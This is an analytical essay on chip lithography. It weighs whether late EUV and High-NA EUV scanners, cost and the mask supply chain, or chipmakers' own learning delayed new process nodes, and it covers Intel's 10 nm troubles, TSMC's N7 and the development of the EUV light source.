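The method produces only straight, parallel lines, so designers can't put a bend in a wire. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, estimated in *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond* (2014) that a 10 nm chip laid out only in straight lines would be 15 percent larger.

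Besides distorting the mask pattern in advance, engineers can use software to choose the mask pattern and the shape of the illumination together, which is called source-mask optimisation. In an imec test on a 10 nm wiring layer that took three exposures, this increased the depth of focus from 70 to 86 nm.

Chipmakers deserve only part of the credit. The industry did without a new type of scanner partly because the old type kept getting better. Van den Brink's slides list an overlay of 7 nm on real products for ASML's 2009 immersion scanner and less than 3.5 nm for the one planned for 2015. Without that improvement, splitting a layer over three or four masks would have produced far more bad chips.

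### Thirty-four steps or nine

ASML's count of 34 lithography steps against nine comes from the same slides, which also show how many times the fab would have to measure overlay.

| Node | Scanner | Lithography steps | Overlay measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | Immersion | 6 | 7 |
| 20 nm | Immersion | 8 | 9–11 |
| 10 nm | Immersion | 23 | 36–40 |
| 7 nm | Immersion | 34 | 59–65 |
| 7 nm | EUV | 9 | 12 |

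The masks counted on the 7 nm slide belong to just seven of a chip's dozens of layers. One of the seven takes nine exposures with immersion, and none takes more than two with EUV. The company selling the EUV machine also made this count as a forecast, four years before anyone produced 7 nm chips in volume. The saving on a real product was much smaller. Samsung (2018) put it at about 20 percent of all masks for its first EUV process.

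In 2014, Intel and ASML disagreed openly about whether 7 nm was possible without EUV, as eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* reports. ASML's Van den Brink said some layers would need as many as 13 passes through an immersion machine and that chipmakers would have to use EUV to keep the cost down. Mark Bohr, a senior Intel engineer who was researching 7 nm full time, said he would like to have EUV but couldn't bet Intel's future on it, and that 7 nm was "doable in my opinion without EUV".

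Immersion scanners could handle so many exposures because they are fast. According to SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law*, an article by van den Brink, one of them processed 1.5 million wafers in a year, or about 4,100 a day. The EUV machines at customers' sites had managed a little over 600 in a day. If a wafer needs 34 exposures with immersion and nine with EUV, an EUV scanner must process roughly 1,100 wafers a day to keep up with that immersion scanner. This estimate ignores the price of the machines and the extra deposition and etching, but it is close to the 1,000 a day that eeNews Europe gives as the threshold for commercial use. Below that speed, a chipmaker that had learned multi-patterning had little reason to wait for EUV.

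### 7 nm with and without EUV

TSMC proved Bohr right with N7, its first 7 nm process, which used only DUV. Shilov (2018), in *TSMC*, dates the start of high-volume production to April 2018. TSMC (2018) expected customers to have completed more than 50 chip designs for N7 by the end of that year. TSMC's *Excellent power, performance and area benefit, proven process maturity* adds that N7 set company records for how quickly defects fell and output rose. A year after the launch, N7 brought in 22 percent of TSMC's revenue. There is little sign here that a missing lithography tool delayed the node.

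TSMC then made N7+, a version of N7 that used EUV for only four layers, none of them critical, so that it could learn to run the new scanners without making the process depend on them. The two processes are about as close to a controlled comparison as the industry offers. TSMC (2019) reported that N7+ had entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019, with yields similar to N7's and 15 to 20 percent more density. Going without EUV therefore delayed a density gain of up to 20 percent by at most a year. The effect was probably smaller, because some of the gain came from smaller circuit blocks.

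Samsung built its first 7 nm process, 7LPP, around EUV and announced in October 2018 that it had started making wafers, about six months after TSMC had started on N7. The first chip, the Exynos 9825, didn't appear until August 2019. According to Frumusanu (2019), in *Samsung Announces the Exynos 9825 SoC*, this left Samsung in an awkward position earlier that year, when it sold its Galaxy S10 phone with either its own 8 nm chip or a Qualcomm chip that TSMC had made at 7 nm. Samsung's chip was less efficient, probably because of the older process. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's 7nm Exynos 9825 Updates Efficiency (But Not Much Else)* also concludes that adopting EUV meant staying a little behind TSMC.

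Samsung's early start seems to have gained it little. TechInsights judged the densest circuit blocks of 7LPP to be comparable with those of N7. Qualcomm (2018) said it expected to use 7LPP for its future 5G chips, and Samsung made at least one of them, the Snapdragon 765G. Samsung also got some practice with EUV, but only about half a year before TSMC, and it didn't expect to have an additional EUV line for high-volume production until 2020.

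So at 7 nm the scanner may well have delayed Samsung, which had tied its process to EUV, but not TSMC. Whether a late machine delays a node depends partly on whether the chipmaker has chosen a process that requires it.

### Intel's 10 nm

Intel, also working without EUV, did worst of the three. It planned to ship its first 10 nm processors in the second half of 2016. According to Shilov (2018), in *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*, Intel announced in July 2015 that difficulties with multi-patterning had pushed volume production to late 2017, and it then missed that date too. In early 2018 it shipped a few chips but wouldn't tell Shilov who the customer was. That April it postponed volume production until 2019. According to SemiAnalysis' *Is Intel Back*, 10 nm reached the market at low volume in 2020, when TSMC was already shipping tens of thousands of 5 nm wafers a month.

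On the *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the low yields came from "not having EUV" and from defects caused by multi-patterning, with some features needing four, five or six rounds. He also said Intel had tried to make 10 nm 2.7 times as dense as 14 nm, and told an analyst, "We think we bit off a little too much in this case." Intel's target for 14 nm had been 2.4 times the density of the previous node, and he put the usual figure for other companies at 1.5 to 2.0.

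The density target made the patterning harder. For its finest wires Intel chose a pitch of 36 nm, which Semiconductor Digest (2017) called "really ambitious" because going below 40 nm meant either quadruple patterning or three separate exposures. Double patterning with an immersion scanner can reach a pitch of 38 nm at best. TSMC stayed just above that limit, at 40 nm, while Intel's choice required an extra round of deposition and etching on its most difficult layers.

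TSMC also increased density more gradually than Intel. N7 is a little over three times as dense as TSMC's 16 nm process, but there was a 10 nm node in between, so each step increased density by a factor of about 1.7. Intel attempted nearly the same total increase in a single step.

Intel's process had other new features. WikiChip Fuse lists cobalt in the contacts and the finest wires, where chipmakers had used other metals, and contacts placed directly on top of a transistor's gate instead of off to the side. Placing the contact over the gate saves space but leaves less room for error. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, Intel reported that cobalt halved the electrical resistance of the vertical connections and withstood the wear that current causes in thin wires five times as well.

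It's hard to say how much of the delay came from each of these. Multi-patterning is the only specific technical cause that Intel named at the time. The evidence that cobalt contributed is thinner. Demerjian, of the trade site SemiAccurate, was reporting trouble with it from around the start of 2018, but Intel wouldn't discuss the problems the press had heard about. Tom's Hardware's *Intel hedges its bet for High-NA EUV with the 14A process node* (2025) says that Intel has since given a broader explanation, that it made too many big bets on new techniques at once.

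### The scanner Intel didn't wait for

Intel originally planned to use High-NA EUV for 18A, the node it now makes laptop chips on, but later dropped the plan. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel said 18A had developed faster than expected and the machines wouldn't be ready in time. The dates support this explanation, though it is flattering to a late supplier. According to SemiWiki (2026), Intel expected 18A to be ready for production by late 2024. The first High-NA production machine didn't leave ASML until April 2025.

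18A still ran late. David Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer, told investors in 2026 that "we tried to do too much at once", and that Intel had been trying to raise performance and yield at the same time. He didn't blame the scanner. Intel had plenty of low-NA EUV experience by then, and the finest wires in its 18A laptop chips have a pitch of 36 nm, which a low-NA machine can resolve in one exposure.

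The case is good evidence for the learning view, but Intel may have settled on wires that coarse because it didn't expect to have a High-NA machine. If so, the machine's late arrival made 18A less dense without delaying it, and a list of launch dates wouldn't show that.

For 14A, the next node, Intel has prepared two versions of the most demanding layers. One uses a single High-NA exposure, and the other uses three low-NA exposures and about 40 process steps. Customers can use the same design for either, and Intel says the yields match. Intel prepared both partly because of its experience at 10 nm. Now that it has learned both methods, a late or disappointing scanner shouldn't delay the node.

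### Was the missing scanner to blame for 10 nm?

Someone who thinks scanners set the pace can also cite Intel's 10 nm node as evidence. Intel had hoped to use EUV for that node in 2015. A single EUV exposure could have printed the 36 nm wires without quadruple patterning. On this reading, Intel lost three or four years because it went ahead without EUV, while TSMC, through luck or care, stopped just short of the point where working without it becomes much harder.

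Both sides may be right. If EUV had been ready on time, Intel's 10 nm node would probably have come out earlier, which makes the scanner a pacing constraint. But the node would probably also have come out earlier if Intel had settled for 40 nm wires and kept its old metals.

TSMC's N7 is the best available evidence on whether the tools or the chipmaker's own learning mattered more. WikiChip Fuse rates the 7 nm processes of TSMC and its peers as "more or less comparable" to Intel's 10 nm in density, and SemiAnalysis puts N7 ahead. TSMC reached that density in April 2018 without EUV, so the lack of EUV alone can't explain Intel's trouble. The state of immersion scanners could explain why Intel missed 2016, since it was attempting it two years before TSMC, when the scanners had only just become good enough, but it doesn't explain why Intel missed 2018 too.

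Intel's approach to fixing its 10 nm process also suggests that its own learning set the date. Krzanich said the fixes were improvements to steps such as lithography and cleaning, to make the multi-patterning work. An analyst suggested skipping 10 nm and going straight to 7 nm, where Intel planned to start using EUV. Krzanich rejected the idea, partly because what Intel learned on 10 nm would carry over. The 10 nm process eventually reached the market without EUV.

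Intel's defect records, which it hasn't published, would come closest to settling the matter. They should show which layers were ruining chips between 2016 and 2019. If most of the failures were in the wiring that EUV would have printed in one exposure, the lack of an EUV scanner would explain much of the delay. If they were in the cobalt or in the contacts on top of the gates, an EUV scanner would have helped much less.

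The records wouldn't show why Intel set such aggressive goals. Krzanich said on the same call that the company chose them to hit its cost targets.

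## The case that cost and the surrounding supply chain set the date

A chipmaker can own a working scanner and still not use it in production. TSMC has bought many High-NA machines, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, joked to shareholders in June 2026 that "it would even be a bit embarrassing to say how many". The company uses them only for research, and Wei gave cost as the reason, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026).

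Some people think cost and the supply chain set the date of a new node, because making a new scanner cheaper to use than the old one, and getting masks, resists and inspection machines ready for it, can take years longer than getting the scanner to work.

### What the chipmakers plan

TSMC is in the least hurry to adopt High-NA EUV. It plans to start production on A16 in 2027, A14 in 2028, and A12 and A13 in 2029, all with low-NA EUV. *TSMC maps dual-track roadmap to 2029 with A12, A13 and N2U* (van Gerven, 2026) quotes Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, calling High-NA "very, very expensive". In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reiterates it doesn't need High-NA EUV for 1.4nm-class process technology*, Zhang said the company would adopt High-NA when it brought a "meaningful, measurable benefit", and would time the move for the best return on investment. TSMC isn't short of money, since it expects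 capital spending of up to $56 billion in 2026. It now plans to use High-NA in volume production from 2030, and on more layers after that as transistors get more complex (TSMC, 2026).

The nodes TSMC is making without High-NA are modest steps. A14 packs about 20 percent more transistors into the same area than N2, and A13 shrinks A14's chips by about 6 percent. Each step from 16 nm to N7 raised density by about 70 percent. A supporter of the scanner view could say that TSMC keeps to its schedule by settling for smaller density gains at each node. TSMC hasn't said how much denser A14 would have been with High-NA, so it's hard to tell how true this is.

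Samsung plans to use High-NA by 2028 for DRAM, the working memory in computers. The reason, according to ASML (2026), is finer resolution, which makes the process simpler and more efficient. Young Seog Kang, a Samsung memory engineer, had earlier worried about the cost and thought chipmakers might prefer low-NA double patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung rep says High-NA EUV is good for logic fabrication*. SK Hynix also aims to use High-NA for DRAM in 2028, presumably for similar reasons.

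Intel plans to use the High-NA machine on its 14A node, with volume production in 2028. Steven Carson, who leads Intel's work on the machine, said that "High NA avoids excessive multipatterning" (Hogan, 2025, *Turning another EUVL resolution knob*). Because the new machine is a risk, customers can choose a low-NA version of 14A instead (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel confirms high-NA EUV deployment for 14A node*). morethanmoore expects the High-NA version to be quicker to make, because it has fewer steps, but to cost customers more.

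### When one expensive exposure beats several cheap ones

Suppose a layer needs n low-NA exposures, and each costs c. Every exposure after the first also brings extra deposition, etching and measurement, which cost p. One High-NA exposure costs about 2.5c and replaces them all. High-NA is then cheaper when

n × c + (n − 1) × p > 2.5 × c

Steps that both methods need, such as the final etch, cancel out. If the layer needs two low-NA exposures, High-NA is cheaper only if p is more than half of c. If it needs three, the low-NA exposures alone cost 3c, so High-NA is always cheaper.

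The figure of 2.5 goes back to a talk that Luciana Meli of IBM gave at an SPIE conference in February 2025. In *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*, Patel and Koch (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis took it from her data. The data came from simulations and from IBM's work at the High-NA laboratory in Veldhoven, where ASML is based. van Gerven (2025), in *Semianalysis upholds its high-NA EUV cost-effectiveness analysis*, and morethanmoore both took the figure from SemiAnalysis, so there is only one estimate.

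Cost could plausibly set the date of a new node. A High-NA scanner costs about $400 million and exposes 175 wafers an hour, while a low-NA scanner costs about $200 million and exposes 220. The scanner cost per exposure is therefore about 2.5 times as high for High-NA, before counting resist, masks or running costs.

Those speeds assume a dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre for the high-NA scanner and 30 for the low-NA scanner. *ASML Dilemma* (Patel, Koch and Graphein, 2023) explains that the lower dose is fair for double patterning because each exposure prints coarser features. If both machines used 50 millijoules, and the low-NA scanner slowed down in proportion, the ratio would be only about 1.5.

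Meli's talk also gives a way to estimate p. IBM found that a layer with four low-NA exposures costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as a single High-NA pass, so the layer costs 4.25c to 5.25c. The exposures account for 4c, so the three rounds of extra work cost 0.25c to 1.25c, which puts p between 0.08c and 0.42c.

| Low-NA exposures replaced | Cost with low-NA | Cost with High-NA | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
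| 2 | 2.08c to 2.42c | 2.5c | Low-NA, narrowly |
| 3 | 3.17c to 3.83c | 2.5c | High-NA |
| 4 | 4.25c to 5.25c | 2.5c | High-NA |

The result for two exposures may not hold if IBM's ratio includes the steps that both methods share. In that case, p must be higher, and the top of its range would exceed 0.5c if the shared steps cost more than about a quarter of a low-NA exposure.

p should also include the chips that the extra steps ruin. imec's *High NA EUV lithography* lists lower yield among the drawbacks of multi-patterning. Even a tiny loss matters because a finished wafer is worth so much more than one exposure. Suppose it is worth 200 times as much (an invented figure). If the second pass ruins one chip in 400, the loss is 0.5c, and High-NA becomes the cheaper choice.

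ASML and Intel say that SemiAnalysis ignores the value of a simpler process. Mark Phillips, Intel's director of lithography hardware, has said that High-NA costs less than low-NA double patterning for the finest layers. *High-NA EUV lithography is more cost-effective than low-NA EUV double patterning* quotes him as adding that the chipmaker must have trusted the machine to arrive on time and planned its process around it. Intel's results so far give this argument limited support. Yields match on the layers that Intel prints both ways, so skipping the extra passes hasn't visibly saved any chips, though the High-NA process is also much newer.

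IBM found that a single High-NA exposure might not print small enough gaps between the ends of neighbouring wires. Low-NA multi-patterning cuts those gaps with a separate mask. High-NA might need an extra etching step to do the same, which would raise its cost above 2.5c.

### A crossover around 2030

Patel and colleagues built a fuller cost model in December 2023 and found that low-NA double patterning would stay cheaper than High-NA until about 2030. In their model, the dose rises steeply as features shrink, so the High-NA scanner has to slow down at each new node. They expect that around 2030 chipmakers will gain density by stacking transistors instead of shrinking them. Features would then stay the same size, and better light sources and resists would let High-NA catch up on cost.

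Almost three years later TSMC chose 2030, which is decent evidence for the cost view. But the same article was wrong to call ASML's goal of shipping 20 High-NA scanners a year by 2028 impossible, since morethanmoore puts current production at 12 to 15 a year.

The low-NA scanner is also getting faster. ASML expects it to reach 330 wafers an hour by 2031, according to TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026). *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware) gives a target of 195 wafers an hour for the EXE:5200D, the fastest High-NA model with a published target. At those speeds and today's prices, a High-NA exposure would cost 3.4 times as much as a low-NA one. Even for a layer that needs three low-NA exposures, High-NA would then be cheaper only if p exceeded 0.2c. This is a pessimistic case for High-NA, because ASML will probably have a faster High-NA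 machine by 2031 too.

Patel and Koch think High-NA would reduce the cost of only about three of the roughly 100 layers at 14A. That small saving gives a chipmaker with a working low-NA process little reason to risk a new machine. TSMC probably has even less reason to hurry than Intel, since it had 56 percent of the world's installed EUV scanners in 2023.

### Chips that don't fit

Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider*, doubts that price is TSMC's real reason for holding off on High-NA. He points out that double patterning takes two low-NA scanners to do the work of one High-NA scanner, and that the two together cost about the same as the one. DRAM makers are adopting High-NA even though DRAM is the most cost-sensitive kind of chip. He thinks that TSMC's customers object to the size of the exposure field, and that TSMC cites price because it hates to talk about customers.

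The High-NA optics shrink the mask pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so a standard 6-inch mask covers only half the usual field. The largest chip that fits is 429 square millimetres, down from 858. Memory chips are far smaller than that, but Nellis explains in *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools* that Nvidia, Google and others design data-centre chips of up to about 800 square millimetres.

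A designer can divide a chip that is too large for a single exposure into smaller ones and connect them in the package. The alternative is stitching, in which the scanner prints the two halves of a layer from separate masks so that the wires meet in the middle. The second exposure can be slightly out of place, or differ from the first in dose or focus, according to *Design and process-friendly High-NA EUV stitching options* (2024). Designers therefore have to avoid certain patterns near the seam, as Ban shows in *Tuning Design And Process For High-NA EUV Stitching*.

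Stitching also makes masks harder to check. After repairing a mask, engineers simulate the image it will print. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Germain Fenger of the design-software company Synopsys says that the image at a seam comes from two masks and that no existing tool can load both.

Intel thinks these problems are manageable. It aligned High-NA layers with low-NA ones to within 0.6 nm, and Intel and ASML concluded that stitching carried no penalty. ASML (2026) says Intel's customers can either fit their designs within the half field or use Intel's stitching tools. Patel and Koch aren't sure customers will accept a stitched chip, and they expect at least some restrictions on its design.

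High-NA's smaller field adds to its cost when a chip has to be stitched, because stitching slows the tool. ASML's planned EXE:5200C should expose 190 wafers an hour without stitching but only 160 with it. If the estimate of 2.5c assumes no stitching, a stitched High-NA exposure costs about 3c. A layer that takes two low-NA exposures would then be cheaper with High-NA only if p were about as large as c. Zhang and Hutcheson could therefore both be right about large AI chips.

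TSMC's later announcement only partly fits Hutcheson's account. The company committed to High-NA in September 2026, in the same press release that announced a project with ASML to make larger masks. But it plans to start in 2030 with 6-inch masks, before the larger ones are ready, so it can evidently use the machine for some products despite the half field.

### A mask twice the size

The larger mask measures 6 by 12 inches, and the companies call it a 12-inch mask. It would restore the full field and make stitching unnecessary. ASML and its customers considered larger masks when they designed High-NA, but according to Patel and colleagues, they accepted the smaller field because it left almost everything outside the scanner unchanged.

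Lithographers have used the 6-inch square mask format since the 1980s, and nearly every machine that makes or handles a mask is built for it. The table draws mainly on a workshop that Frank Abboud, an Intel vice president, organised for more than 60 people from the industry. *Highlights of the mask industry workshop on 6"x12" mask format for EUVL* (Abboud, 2023) summarises the workshop.

| Part of the supply chain | What it needs for a 12-inch mask |
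|---|---|
| Mask blanks | Blanks of twice the area without defects, and a common standard |
| Deposition, coating, etching and cleaning | Machines that treat an oblong mask as evenly as a square one |
| Mask writing, inspection and measurement | New stages and motion control |
| Pellicles | Larger films, which suppliers can already make from carbon nanotubes |
| Transport | New pods and loading ports, and agreement on which way round the mask travels |
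| Scanner | Mainly a new mask stage |

The suppliers saw "no fundamental showstoppers". They expected two to three years of engineering, and the workshop's estimate for a pilot line was around 2028. In April 2026 ASML was still telling van Gerven that it wasn't working on larger masks. That September, ASML and TSMC announced a plan to have a pilot line by 2031 and the whole system ready for production by 2033.

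By the suppliers' estimate, they could have finished by 2026 if they had started right after the workshop. Much of the delay seems to come from getting everyone to commit. Abboud wrote that companies couldn't justify the work to their shareholders without a "commercial win". ASML also had a reason to hesitate. Patel and Koch estimate that it earns $200 million to $300 million more by selling two standard High-NA scanners than one that takes large masks.

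Mask makers risk building a second production line that too few customers want. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, Ezequiel Russell of the memory maker Micron says he expects ASML to bring the large format to low-NA scanners as well. He says that would spread the cost over more masks, but companies that couldn't afford the change might lose access to new scanners.

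All three leading chipmakers now support the plan, but only TSMC has given a schedule for it, according to Chen (2026) in *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*. Patel and Koch compare the change to a new wafer size, and the nearest precedent, the industry's attempt to move to 450 mm wafers, failed despite Intel's money.

Marco Pieters of ASML told Nellis that larger masks would raise the scanners' productivity by 40 percent. At the 2023 workshop, ASML had put the gain at 15 percent if the two halves of the mask carried the same pattern and 40 percent if they differed, as they do for a chip that would otherwise need stitching. Pieters's figure therefore applies to large chips.

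In the break-even calculation, a 15 percent gain cuts the cost of an unstitched High-NA exposure from 2.5c to about 2.2c, and a 40 percent gain cuts the cost of a stitched one from 3c to about 2.1c. High-NA would then cost less than two low-NA exposures if p were more than about 0.2c for unstitched exposures or 0.1c for stitched ones, which is well within the range that IBM's data imply. Larger masks could therefore make High-NA worthwhile on many more layers, unless the added cost of the new masks and scanners cancels the gain.

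### Resists and finer masks

High-NA also needs new resists. The depth of focus falls from about 62 nm on a low-NA scanner to about 22 nm on a High-NA one, and the resist has to be thinner than that, or part of it will be out of focus. But a thin film of ordinary organic polymer resist wears away before the etching is finished. Resists that contain metal oxides last longer, and most of the High-NA results at the 2025 SPIE conference used them. Patel and Koch expect chipmakers to adopt the scanner and the new resists together, on a few critical layers.

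The masks must also carry finer detail. Engineers add tiny marks beside the lines on a mask to keep the image sharp over a greater depth. The marks mustn't print, so on a High-NA mask they may have to be as small as 15 nm. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask-software company D2S, told Semiconductor Engineering that the resists mask makers use for fast writing can't reliably produce marks of that size. Writing each mask would take longer with a slower resist, and a stitched layer needs two.

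EUV specialists rank these problems above the scanner's. The steering committee of the main EUV conference voted resists its greatest concern every year from 2021 to 2025 (Itani, 2025, *International Conference on EUVL 2025 Conference Report*). Masks for High-NA have come second since 2023. High-NA's patterning performance, including its shallow focus, entered the list only in 2025, in third place. The ranking shows where the committee thinks work remains, but that work wouldn't necessarily delay a node.

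Some of this work can start before the scanner arrives. A chipmaker normally needs test wafers from the new scanner to calibrate the software that corrects its mask patterns, so usable masks usually come many months after the scanner. Intel instead calibrated its software with simulations and low-NA exposures, and had High-NA masks ready almost as soon as the scanner was running.

### Is cost just another name for an immature scanner?

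Someone who thinks scanners set the pace could object that a scanner is expensive to use because it is slow and often out of order. If ASML improved it, the cost problem would go away, so a chipmaker waiting for lower costs is waiting for a better scanner.

For the first EUV generation, waiting for EUV to become cost-competitive was largely the same as waiting for a better tool. Patel and Koch write that at 7 nm the light source was at first too weak for EUV to compete on cost with DUV quadruple patterning. A brighter source would have fixed that.

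Immaturity explains only part of High-NA's cost. Availability was 84 percent in July 2026, and ASML's long-run target is 93 percent. If IBM's estimate assumed something like the July figure, reaching the target would cut the cost of an exposure from 2.5c to about 2.3c. If the scanner also became as fast as today's low-NA machine, the cost would fall to around 2c or slightly less. High-NA would then be cheaper than double patterning, so immaturity may well be why it is more expensive on those layers now. But a High-NA exposure would still cost about twice as much as a low-NA one, because the machine costs twice as much to buy.

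Immaturity explains only part of the difference in speed between High-NA and low-NA scanners. Finer features need more light however well the scanner runs, and the half field is a permanent part of the High-NA design. ASML chose that design so that mask makers wouldn't have to adopt a new format, which means the limit comes partly from the supply chain. Low-NA scanners are improving too, partly because ASML can fit them with the faster stages it developed for High-NA.

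The cost view explains when chipmakers adopt a scanner better than it explains when they release a node. TSMC plans a new process for consumer chips every year and one for high-performance computing every two years. A cheaper High-NA scanner might have changed how TSMC makes A14, and perhaps made the chips denser, but there is little reason to think A14 would have arrived before 2028.

That could change in the 2030s. TrendForce cites an expectation that low-NA multi-patterning will become increasingly limited at nodes around 1 nm and below, and that chipmakers will need High-NA there. If designers of the largest AI chips still refuse stitching by then, they will have to split their chips into smaller ones or wait for the 12-inch mask, which won't be ready before 2033.

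## Why the EUV light source took so long

The light source was the last major part of the EUV scanner to become good enough for production. In October 2012, ASML (2012) reported that its next scanner could print 16 nm features and align layers to within 1.3 nm. But the light sources at its customers' sites produced at most 11 watts, about a tenth of ASML's target.

Some people blame physics for the delay, because nobody had ever made this kind of light in such quantities. If they are right, chipmakers could have done little to get EUV sooner, and a late scanner could hold up a node. Others blame limited funding and weak demand, since DUV kept improving. In that case, the industry got EUV roughly when it became willing to pay for it, which fits the cost view better.

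### From tin droplet to beam

An EUV scanner's light comes from tin droplets that a laser heats into a plasma, so engineers call this a laser-produced plasma source. Cymer, a San Diego company that also makes the lasers for DUV scanners, did most of the development. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes how their team's source works.

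Gas pressure pushes molten tin out of a nozzle in a thin jet. The jet breaks up into about five million drops a second, which merge in flight in groups of about 100 to form 50,000 larger droplets a second. Each droplet is about 30 micrometres wide and has to arrive within 2 micrometres of the same point.

The main laser is a carbon dioxide (CO2) laser of more than 20 kilowatts. It can't focus its beam to a spot as small as a tin droplet, so much of its energy would miss. A weaker pulse therefore hits the droplet first and spreads it into a disc or fine mist about as wide as the beam. The main pulse then turns the tin into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

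The plasma emits light in all directions, but the collector, a curved mirror beside it, catches only the light from one side. The collector focuses this light through a small opening into the scanner. Engineers measure the source's power at this opening, called the intermediate focus.

Each explosion also throws tin at the collector mirror. Thin hydrogen gas in the chamber slows the fast tin ions and carries heat away. The plasma splits some of the hydrogen into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror to form stannane, a gas that the pumps remove. Some of the stannane breaks down before it leaves the chamber and deposits its tin again. The hydrogen also absorbs up to 20 or 30 percent of the EUV light.

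### Why it needs so much power

The scanner's mirrors lose most of the light. Ten mirrors that each reflect 70 percent of the light pass on 2.8 percent of it. At 67 percent, the figure Fomenkov and colleagues use, they pass on 1.8 percent. A three-point drop in each mirror's reflectivity therefore cuts the light that gets through by about a third.

Real scanners lose even more, because the mirrors age, gas absorbs some light, and the mirrors don't reflect every wavelength the source emits. The fullest public estimate from the early years is in a book edited by Vivek Bakshi of SEMATECH. The book's opening chapter, by Bakshi, in *EUV Source Technology*, surveys the sources of early 2005. In the next chapter, Ota and colleagues trace the light through a scanner:

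| Stage | Share that gets through | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate focus | | 115 W |
| Mirrors that light the mask | 8.4% | 9.7 W |
| Allowance for ageing parts | 63% | 6.1 W |
| Mask | 65% | 4.0 W |
| Six mirrors that form the image | 8.1% | 0.32 W |

The starting figure of 115 watts is calculated from the power needed at the wafer. At 100 wafers an hour, each wafer gets 36 seconds. Under the model's assumptions, the scanner spends 27 of them moving the wafer, which leaves nine for exposure. The scanner exposes about 556 square centimetres of each wafer. At a dose of 5 millijoules per square centimetre, this takes about 2.9 joules, including a small loss at the edges of the field. Over nine seconds, that is 0.32 watts. Less than 0.3 percent of the light reaches the wafer, so the source has to produce 115 watts.

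The planned EUV dose turned out to be far too low. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons. With so few photons, the number that lands on each spot varies noticeably by chance, which roughens edges and can leave holes unopened. Chipmakers therefore needed slower resists, which take a higher dose.

The power target rose as a result. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012), a review by another Cymer team, put it at 250 watts for 100 wafers an hour with a 15-millijoule resist. Lammers reported in *EUV Remains Elusive* that Yan Borodovsky of Intel wanted more than 1,000 watts for the hardest layers. Faster stages reduced the power needed. By 2017 Fomenkov and colleagues assumed that the scanner would spend 60 percent of its time exposing wafers instead of 25 percent,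 so 200 watts was enough even at 20 millijoules.

Producing those 200 watts took more than 20,000 watts of laser power, and only about half a watt reached the wafer.

### The sources that lost

In 2005 more than eight companies and consortia were developing powerful EUV sources, according to Bakshi. They disagreed about which material to heat and how to heat it.

Xenon was popular at first because it is an inert gas and doesn't coat the mirrors. But only xenon atoms that have lost ten electrons emit light near 13.5 nm, and no xenon experiment had turned more than 1 percent of the input energy into useful light. Tin atoms emit near 13.5 nm when they have lost anywhere from eight to twelve electrons, so tin turns several times as much of the energy into useful light, but it coats the mirrors.

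The best fuel also depends on the laser. Farrar and colleagues tested three fuels as solid targets and measured the share of laser energy that became useful EUV light:

| Laser | Xenon | Tin | Lithium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excimer (351 nm) | – | 0.5–1% | 2–2.5% |
| Solid-state (1,064 nm) | 0.5–1% | 2–2.5% | 2–2.5% |
| CO2 (10,600 nm) | 0.5–1% | 4–5% | 1–1.5% |

In November 2004 Cymer was planning to use lithium, according to *EUV Source Power Reported Up* (2004). This may be because, as the table shows, lithium works much better than tin with excimer lasers, the kind Cymer already made for DUV scanners. Cymer later switched to tin and a CO2 laser. EUVA, a publicly funded Japanese consortium, proposed the same combination, according to Laser Focus World's *EUVA consortium develops 104 Watt LPP light source for EUV lithography*.

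Other groups built discharge sources, which squeeze and heat the fuel with a strong electric current instead of a main laser. Around the start of 2005 this approach seemed to be ahead, with tin discharge sources at 50 watts and tin laser sources at 3 watts. Bakshi, who chaired SEMATECH's workshop on sources, called the result a breakthrough that would let the industry focus on other problems. The organisers of the main EUV conference left source power out of their top three concerns.

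XTREME, one of the two companies, estimated the 50 watts by measuring 400 watts at the plasma and calculating how much of it a scanner could collect. The electrodes in a discharge source sit close to the plasma and must withstand orders of magnitude more heat than those in a laser source, according to Farrar and colleagues. XTREME and Philips spread the heat with rotating electrodes covered in liquid tin. But SPIE's *Extreme ultraviolet sources enable future chip manufacturing* explains that controlling the dose limited this design to fewer than 10,000 pulses a second, so more power required a bigger explosion with each pulse.

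By May 2007, SEMATECH considered laser sources the most promising, though it had once seen them as a "dark horse" (Semiconductor Digest, 2007). The Japanese lighting company Ushio took over XTREME and Philips's EUV business and kept working on discharge sources. After 15 years of work, it found its first customer, in mask-making rather than chip production (van Gerven, *Ushio sells its first EUV light source*).

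More money probably would not have avoided all of the delay. Researchers at EUV LLC had six candidate sources and rated them every six months. According to SPIE, the tin laser source that was eventually chosen initially ranked last.

### Headline watts and usable watts

Announced power figures often bore little relation to the power a factory could use, because a source can be very bright in short bursts but then have to stay off for a while. Farrar and colleagues got about 160 watts from an experimental source in 2012, but it was on only about 3 percent of the time, so it averaged around 5 watts. Another source reached 90 watts in bursts and averaged 18.

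The dose must also stay within half a percent of its target. Pulses vary in energy, so the source keeps some power in reserve to make up for weak ones. The first sources at customers' sites held back about 45 percent of their power for this.

Forecasts of the light source's power were also poor. In July 2011, ASML and its two light-source suppliers said they could deliver nearly 100 watts by about the end of the year. Cymer was then upgrading its sources to 11 watts, according to IEEE Spectrum's *EUV light makers playing catchup*.

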